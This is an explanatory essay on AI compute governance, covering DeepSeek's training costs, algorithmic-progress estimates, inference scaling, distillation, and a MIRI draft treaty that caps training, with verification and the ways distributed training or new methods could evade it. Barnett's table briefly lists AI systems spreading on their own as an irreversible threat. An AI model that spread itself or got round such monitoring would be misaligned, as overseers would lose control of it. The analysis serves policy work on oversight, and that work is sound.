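In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model earlier that year. On many standard tests V3 did about as well as the leading American models. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through problems step by step. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of American AI policy, says R1 encouraged people who argued that a leading AI developer no longer needed huge numbers of the best chips, and that export limits were therefore based on a mistake.

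### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. It published the chip-hours for V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and those for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table prices both at $2 per chip-hour, the rental rate DeepSeek assumed for V3.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
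| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | about 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: preparing data and training | about 46,000 | $0.09 million |

V3's total of about $5.6 million covers only chip time at rental prices, so it leaves out salaries and the cost of building DeepSeek's cluster. DeepSeek notes that it also leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. R1's figures likewise leave out trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

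So the $5.6 million figure badly understates what DeepSeek spent to develop V3. It is a better guide to what a competent follower would have to spend on chips, because the follower can read DeepSeek's reports and skip many of the failed experiments. The follower's cost is the relevant one for a regulator worried about imitation.

V3 has 37 billion parameters active for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the "six times" rule gives:

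6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European Union's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1 added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours, so it probably stayed well below both. During the extra training, R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and the training made the better answers more likely. Yet this small addition raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

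*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3's chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama. Meta used 11 times as many hours and, by the "six times" rule, nearly 12 times as many operations. Dividing operations by hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both companies, so nearly all of DeepSeek's saving in chip-hours came from needing fewer operations.

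### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and picks eight, which work alongside a shared part that processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle. DeepSeek prevents this by adding a small correction to each expert's score. It lowers the correction when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

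V3 also compresses its attention memory, the record of a conversation that a chip has to reread for every new token. The chip stores a much smaller version and rebuilds what it needs from that. This mainly saves memory when the model is in use and does little to reduce training compute. But it weakens any export limit based on memory bandwidth, because each chip can handle longer conversations with the same bandwidth.

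Finally, DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so if the system scales a large block of values to fit one very large value, the small ones lose detail. DeepSeek scaled values in small groups, so an extreme value affected only its own group, and kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

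Of these three techniques, only the mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of operations counted toward a training-compute threshold. Lower precision doesn't reduce that number, because an 8-bit operation still counts as one operation, but it helped V3 make up for time lost to communication. V3's experts were spread over many machines, so the chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by having the chips do both at once.

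### A break or more of the same

Llama is a poor baseline for measuring how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. The comparison implies an almost twelvefold drop in about five months, but Meta had chosen a dense design when mixture-of-experts models were already well established. Sanderson and colleagues cite an earlier one, Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times faster than a comparable dense model. Much of V3's advantage over Llama therefore came from methods that were available before Meta started work on Llama.

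GPT-4 is a fairer starting point. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes it as the first training run to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Twenty-one months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, after training with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed had therefore fallen at least threefold. Earlier research suggested a threefold fall every year, which would have meant a nearly sevenfold drop over that period. The comparison is loose because OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, but it gives no reason to think V3 broke the trend.

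Rhodium Group reached a similar view in early 2025. It said algorithmic progress complements large amounts of compute, and it expected American developers to use DeepSeek's methods to build bigger models. It saw DeepSeek's openness with a reasoning model as the new development. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's parameters, explained how it had trained the model, and charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for the comparable o1.

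If V3 was ordinary progress, regulators should expect more models like it, and how soon depends on how fast the trend is.

### Measuring the trend

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's error at predicting standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula adapted from the scaling laws:

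error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages each year, and estimated those percentages from the data. In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a roughly threefold fall each year.

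Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their estimate. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Developers were adding compute and improving their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The estimate also counts better training data as better algorithms.

Anson Ho has since criticised his own study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. One critic calculated that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

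Evidence from more recent models suggests the opposite. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of test scores, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. A weighted average across levels gives 60-fold, but the weights are a matter of judgement. Epoch AI points out that such lines often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

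The threefold and 60-fold figures also measure different things. The study of 2012 to 2023 covers only the main training run, while the newer analysis includes post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. This difference explains part of the twentyfold gap between the figures, and the rest is a real disagreement.

Other estimates are closer to the old trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate calculated from the prices of open models. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only about 1.6-fold, but holds data and model size fixed, which excludes two of the main ways developers improve efficiency. Ho's own best guess in 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

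Regulators should not base a rule on any one of these numbers. They can reasonably plan for a range from threefold to 60-fold, as long as they also allow for slower progress.

### Do the gains need large amounts of compute?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute used, whereas all these estimates treat efficiency as a single multiplier that applies to everyone. The researchers trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget the researchers assume for a notable model in 2023, and adding other improvements gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute,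 the gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

Most other improvements were small and overlapped. Multiplying the gains from each change the researchers tested gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but together the changes produced only a 7.9-fold one.

Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern. They tested techniques they expected to help at any scale and others they expected to help only large models. The first group improved efficiency up to 3.5-fold even in small models. The second group made the smallest models worse but matched the baseline as the models grew.

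If this is right, a secret project with a few chips would benefit much less from algorithmic progress than a large company. A limit on compute would then slow both algorithmic progress and its use. The threat to a training-compute threshold would come mainly from developers who already have a lot of hardware.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. They also assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, the technique that saved DeepSeek the most compute, whereas Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain at about sevenfold and say it requires large scale.

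The other reason is better data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the gains in efficiency. Small developers can use it too. His example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Someone has to train the large model first, but others can then copy much of what it does with little compute. A government that relied on small developers being unable to benefit from progress would also have to stop them from training models to imitate large ones.

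### The compute needed to invent a better method

A government might try to slow the trend by limiting the compute available for research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how well this would have worked in the past. He listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and added up the compute used in the experiments each original paper reported.

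Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Training V3, a transformer, took about 80,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, about that of 50 H100s.

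Barnett then simulated two kinds of cap:

| Cap | Level | Innovations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| On total operations | The compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019 | About half |
| On hardware | Eight H100s | About half |

Both caps are far stricter than anything a government has tried, yet each would still have allowed about 18 of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export limits are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

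The study probably underestimates the compute that went into these discoveries. It omits failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. This matters especially for techniques that help only large models, since a researcher with eight chips might invent one and discard it because it seemed useless. But researchers under a compute cap would waste less compute and look harder for methods that suit small budgets.

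The caps might also work better in the future. For innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels could slow research, but they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what leading developers used for training in 2025.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

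Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency, as *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) first did for data. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given capability, and the *performance effect* is that everyone can get more from their existing budget. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. This opened the task to almost anyone, but it also let large companies train far better classifiers for $1,000.

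Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and reach others later. In the simplest case, budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods. The delay is then:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
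|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, someone with eight H100s could match a model trained at that threshold after about four years, or after just over one year if it falls 60-fold. The leader keeps a hundredfold advantage in compute in both cases, but the faster trend leaves less time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

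The delays are longer than in the simple case if the largest companies keep increasing their budgets faster than others, if efficiency gains appear mostly at large scale, or if leaders keep their methods secret. Leaders have been increasing their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

DeepSeek's record suggests that secrecy delays competitors only briefly. OpenAI did not publish how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, yet DeepSeek released a comparable one about four months later. DeepSeek then published its own methods, so OpenAI could use them too. Leaders can learn from followers who publish, whether or not they publish their own methods, which supports the claim that efficiency helps those with the most compute go further.

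The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute helps little. A similar limit could apply to some kinds of harm. If a model can already help design a dangerous virus, it remains just as dangerous when the leader has a better model, and the better model may not be able to find a cure. Pilz and colleagues therefore urge governments to act early on capabilities that favour attackers.

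Leading AI companies may not be the first to develop a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. A smaller developer could train a specialised biological model with that much compute, and the model could be dangerous.

The delays in the table assume that followers have to train their own models. The biggest exception is when a developer releases a model's parameters. Anyone with enough hardware to run V3 and R1 could download them and use them immediately. Access spread mainly because DeepSeek gave the models away, and only partly because it had trained them cheaply. Limits on training compute cannot restore the delay once a developer has released the parameters.

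### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the efficiency estimates cover years when people did nearly all the research, but that is changing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added a piece of code representing very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that AI is helping them.

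This is evidence of faster programming on one product, which isn't the same as faster discovery of better training methods. But AI research involves a lot of programming, so the finding makes faster algorithmic progress more likely.

The size of the increase depends on what economists call the returns to research, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. AI systems that do research could improve themselves faster and faster if this number is above one, but the process would slow down if it is below one. Published estimates fall on both sides of one.

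Ho thinks the new evidence could make a runaway either more or less likely. Many of these estimates assume threefold progress a year, and a higher rate would raise the likelihood. But if the largest gains need ever larger training runs, AIs doing research would soon have to wait for chips, as human researchers do. Limits on chips would then slow research more than Barnett's historical study suggests.

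Barnett's plan for halting dangerous AI includes restrictions on research, which inspectors could enforce by tracking the fairly small number of people able to do it. Tracking them would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would halve every delay in the table above.

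## Reasoning models and the shift of compute from training to use

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement charted two ways to raise o1's score on a hard mathematics test. One was more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. The other was to let the finished model compute for longer on each question, which researchers call inference scaling. A training-compute threshold can capture the added reinforcement learning but not the added compute per question.

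### Spending more compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to have the model write a longer chain of reasoning. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do more computation on a question only by writing more, and the later steps can then build on the earlier ones. Reasoning models write about eight times as much as ordinary ones, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

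A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100. More attempts don't help if its chance of success on each attempt is zero. Even when one attempt succeeds, someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy when the answers are computer programs that either pass their tests or fail them, and hard when they are essays.

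Developers can also turn models into *agents*, which use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. Several agents can share a task. According to Anthropic figures quoted by 第一财经, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents uses about 15 times as many.

These methods can be combined, so total compute can get large. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

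### What inference is worth in training compute

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI published the usual estimate of how inference compute can substitute for training compute. As Ord summarises it, using ten times as much compute for inference improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much for pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. The gains often stop after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

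Ord was still relying on this estimate in October 2025. By then developers were training models specifically to make use of long reasoning, so the rate may have improved, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. Treating it as constant gives a rough formula:

equivalent increase in training = (increase in inference)^a, with a between 0.477 and 1

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. To match a model trained with ten times as much compute, which would be well above the threshold, V3 would need 10 to 125 times its usual inference compute.

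V3 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, two for each active parameter, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 7.4 × 10^13 operations. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at 10% of peak speed, would produce a million answers a day.

| Inference per answer | FLOP per answer | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 × 10^13 | 9 |
| 10 times as much | 7.4 × 10^14 | 87 |
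| 125 times as much | 9.3 × 10^15 | about 1,080 |

In Ord's own, more extreme example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That multiple is within the range the formula gives, but gains have tended to stop at or before it. He expects developers to keep raising this limit.

### When users do the inference

Ord mainly argues that the effects on governance depend on who does the extra inference. He first considers a future in which most of it happens when customers use the model.

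A new model would have a smaller immediate impact if it needed more compute to run. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them before they spread.

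Stealing a model would also be less worthwhile, because the thief would still have to pay for inference. Ord thinks models that anyone can download would matter somewhat less for the same reason. Both points apply to people who want to run a model at scale. Someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only a few good answers, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide them.

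Even with 10,000 times the ordinary inference compute, one answer from V3 would take a single H100 about two hours at the speed assumed above. V3 is too large to fit on one chip, but a small cluster could hold it and finish sooner.

### When developers do the inference

Reinforcement learning already makes training hard to separate from inference. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using the model's own answers to practice questions, and generating those answers was inference. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training for Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

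Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. A developer that moves compute into reinforcement learning therefore needs more chip time for the same number of FLOP. A limit on chips accounts for this difference, unlike a training threshold, which counts only FLOP.

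In Ord's second future, a developer could let a model reason at great length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After about every 25,000 games, training adjusted its neural network to predict the moves chosen by its search, which used much more compute. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

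Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. It might stall after a few rounds, or work only in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In October 2025 he wrote that no laboratory had yet been seen to use it successfully for language models.

If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. The European threshold counts inference done during training, so the model would probably exceed it, but Ord says the duties apply only once the company puts the model on the EU market. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that reads the Act as also covering systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean in practice for those systems. Ord wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve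 them.

### Where the compute goes now

Anthropic's spending suggests that the second future deserves at least as much attention as the first. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, so customers accounted for about 40%. In the first half of 2026, their share was less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The two shares come from different kinds of sources, so the fall may not be real, but they give no sign that serving customers is crowding out research.

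A small share of AI developers' research compute goes into the training runs that thresholds count. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest, some of it inference, went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. If Anthropic divides its research compute spending as OpenAI does, final training runs account for about 7% of all the compute it pays for.

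Across the whole industry, inference has a larger share of compute. Yicai (第一财经) reports a McKinsey forecast that inference will grow from 47% of AI compute in 2025 to about 60% in 2030. Many of the chips are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half.

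Outsiders can't follow the shift closely. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, but its filing doesn't report how many tokens its models processed or how much of its contracted capacity is in use, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They want American regulators to require such figures, as regulators already do for barrels of oil. They are concerned with investors, but the same figures would help a government see where compute is going.

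### Whether limits on chips become stronger

If capability depends more on inference, a country or company with few chips might manage to train one good model but still be unable to run it at full capability for many users. In the V3 example, the larger amount of reasoning raises the number of chips needed from 9 to more than 1,000. Limits on chip stocks and cloud access could therefore become more effective as training thresholds become less effective.

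Chips are scarce enough that a company paying a significant premium for short-term compute would quickly feel the loss of a cloud supplier. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term compute that cost it significantly more than long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

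The argument is strongest for limits on total compute and weaker for limits on chip quality or cluster size. Copies of a finished model can serve customers independently, so they can often run on older chips and ordinary networks, which 第一财经 sees as an opportunity for China. China's daily token use grew from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, while American export limits were in force. Ord expects export controls, customer checks and data-centre monitoring to become less effective for this reason.

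Processing speed is also a poor measure of how much inference a set of chips can do, as Nvidia's H20 had already shown. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

A more serious weakness is that a developer may have to pay for the expensive inference only once. MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude to train its own models, according to an Anthropic disclosure that Denain and Wu cite. Suppose a developer had V3 produce 13 million answers, each with 125 times the usual inference:

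(1.3 × 10^7) × (9.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 4% of the compute used to train V3, and the 1,080 chips in the table could do it in 13 days. Training V3 on the finished answers, without the reasoning behind them, would add only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the new model could give equally good answers with the ordinary amount of compute, the developer would need 9 chips for a million answers a day instead of 1,080. A limit on chip stocks would have delayed the developer by about two weeks. Generating the answers and training on them would also use so little compute that it would hardly matter whether a training threshold counted it.

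In practice, a model that used less compute by copying answers would lose some ability. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 when it played without searching. That was still a professional level, but weaker than the earlier program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. Copying answers is therefore most dangerous for tasks where a partial copy is good enough.

Cheaper inference has a similar effect, even without copying. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a capability that costs 125 times too much to use widely would take between nine months and just over two years to become affordable. Limits on chips would then mainly slow the spread of a new capability and do little to keep a determined group from using it.

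### Governing inference directly

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued early in the shift that regulators should look for new bottlenecks. His "pretraining frontier" is the highest capability that developers can reach by scaling pre-training alone with the resources they have. If progress depends on other methods, he expects that more companies will compete at the frontier and that regulators can no longer assume they know which few to watch. He proposes more transparency, more expertise inside government, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms.

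Ord suggests adding a second threshold. A law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any above about 10^24 that has had extra training to prepare it for heavy inference. He admits that this would blur a rule whose main virtue is clarity. The second threshold would also be easy to get around when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone could download a model it doesn't cover and try adding the extra training themselves. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% more chip time.

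Testing models with a generous inference budget seems more promising. A test that gives a model one quick attempt will underestimate what a patient user can get from it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute. Choosing the budget is difficult, since a model that is safe with 100 times the usual inference may not be safe with 10,000 times.

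*Beyond Training*, a companion to Ansari's study of hardware controls, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting each request's reasoning tokens; identifying customers; limiting their usage; suspending access |
| About 2 to 3 years | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran; logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model used |
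| About 5 to 10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The first row looks better than it is because a mechanism counts as deployable if at least one major provider already sells the technology behind it, even if nobody has shown that a regulator could rely on the results. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five, and was more cautious about the other two.

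The ratings also depend heavily on who is trying to evade the controls. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are rated adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model itself, none is rated adequate and seventeen are rated inadequate, because nearly all the mechanisms depend on the operator reporting honestly. Mechanisms meant to detect unusually heavy inference will become less useful as the same capability takes less compute.

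These tools suit a government that wants to supervise commercial services. For example, a regulator could require providers to use their existing billing records to report customers who use extreme amounts of reasoning. But when someone runs a downloaded model on their own chips, no provider keeps records, so *Beyond Training* relies on hardware controls instead.

A regime meant to halt dangerous AI would have difficulty if more inference could make existing models dangerous. Barnett's plan allows inference on these models because he considers them safe enough to leave in use. If one became dangerous this way, inspectors would have to detect forbidden kinds of work or confirm that chips ran only approved models in every cluster large enough to run it, including small ones.

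## A treaty cap on training, tested by distributed training and new kinds of chip

The halt that Barnett describes is based on a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles and proposes numbers for most of its limits. Barnett and the other co-authors all work at MIRI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. That could take decades, so the treaty would have to survive many changes in how AI works.

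### What the treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council, and either could veto its decisions. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that were already above the cap in mid-2025, but could train them further with at most 10^23 FLOP.

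To enforce the cap, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, they perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 50% ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate they take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore do the small training runs the treaty allows, but would be very slow at a banned one.

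Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third in a year, the same cluster could produce the equivalent of the two-year model in eight months. At MIRI's 60-fold rate, it would take 12 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would cover research on training across separate sites, on better AI chips and on better ways to make them.

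Governments would check the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are probably critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. But a project on a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a project would be harder to notice.

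At monitored data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The treaty also allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, but these need the council's unanimous consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites.

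The treaty's emergency provision suits a fast-moving technology well because it lets the head of the technical body change the training cap, the cluster limit or the scope of the research ban immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The European Union's threshold has no such emergency procedure. Officials could also test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see how capable models trained with that much compute have become.

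### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Technical developments | Political developments |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat chip monitoring | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states do not deter or punish violations |
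| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; distributed training advances; research restrictions fail | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new paradigms or inference scaling succeed; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; AI systems spread on their own | None |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. Governments can change their minds about inspections, but a better algorithm remains known once researchers have discovered it. The fourth, the defeat of chip monitoring, is technical. It is reversible because inspectors could fall back on more intrusive checks or have the chips switched off.

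The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and some are debatable. Methods for distributed training are as public as other algorithms, yet Barnett rates their advance as only difficult to reverse, presumably because governments could respond by tracking more chips. Tracking more chips would help little against a new kind of AI that needs very little hardware, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would not be robust to one.

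Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models (inference) would do little to help create superintelligence. Companies have since been racing to automate AI research, so a treaty signed now might have to monitor inference from the start.

### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step. In distributed training, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps before the sites average their changes. The network speed each site needs is roughly:

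network speed = size of the update ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step)

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters of two bytes each, so an update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. If each step takes 10 seconds, exchanging updates after every step requires 16 gigabits per second, which takes a data-centre connection. Exchanging them every 100 steps requires 0.16 gigabits per second, which many homes have. Developers can reduce this further by compressing the updates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the developers of one model, Covenant-72B, made its updates 146 times smaller with almost no loss of quality.

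However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Rahman estimates that exchanging less often wastes only 2% to 10% of the compute in the runs he simulated, but that averaging many copies can waste 10% to 85%. That waste grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger.

The largest runs of this kind still use far less compute than frontier runs. Ansari notes that startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. One of them, INTELLECT-1, was released in late 2024 and used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the "six times" rule. Covenant-72B, from 2026, used eight times as much, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4.

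Covenant-72B used 48% of the training compute the treaty would allow, though only 5% of the amount at which the European Union's duties begin. Doubling its compute would bring distributed training almost to the treaty's cap. A lower cap gives more protection against better algorithms, but distributed training can reach it more easily.

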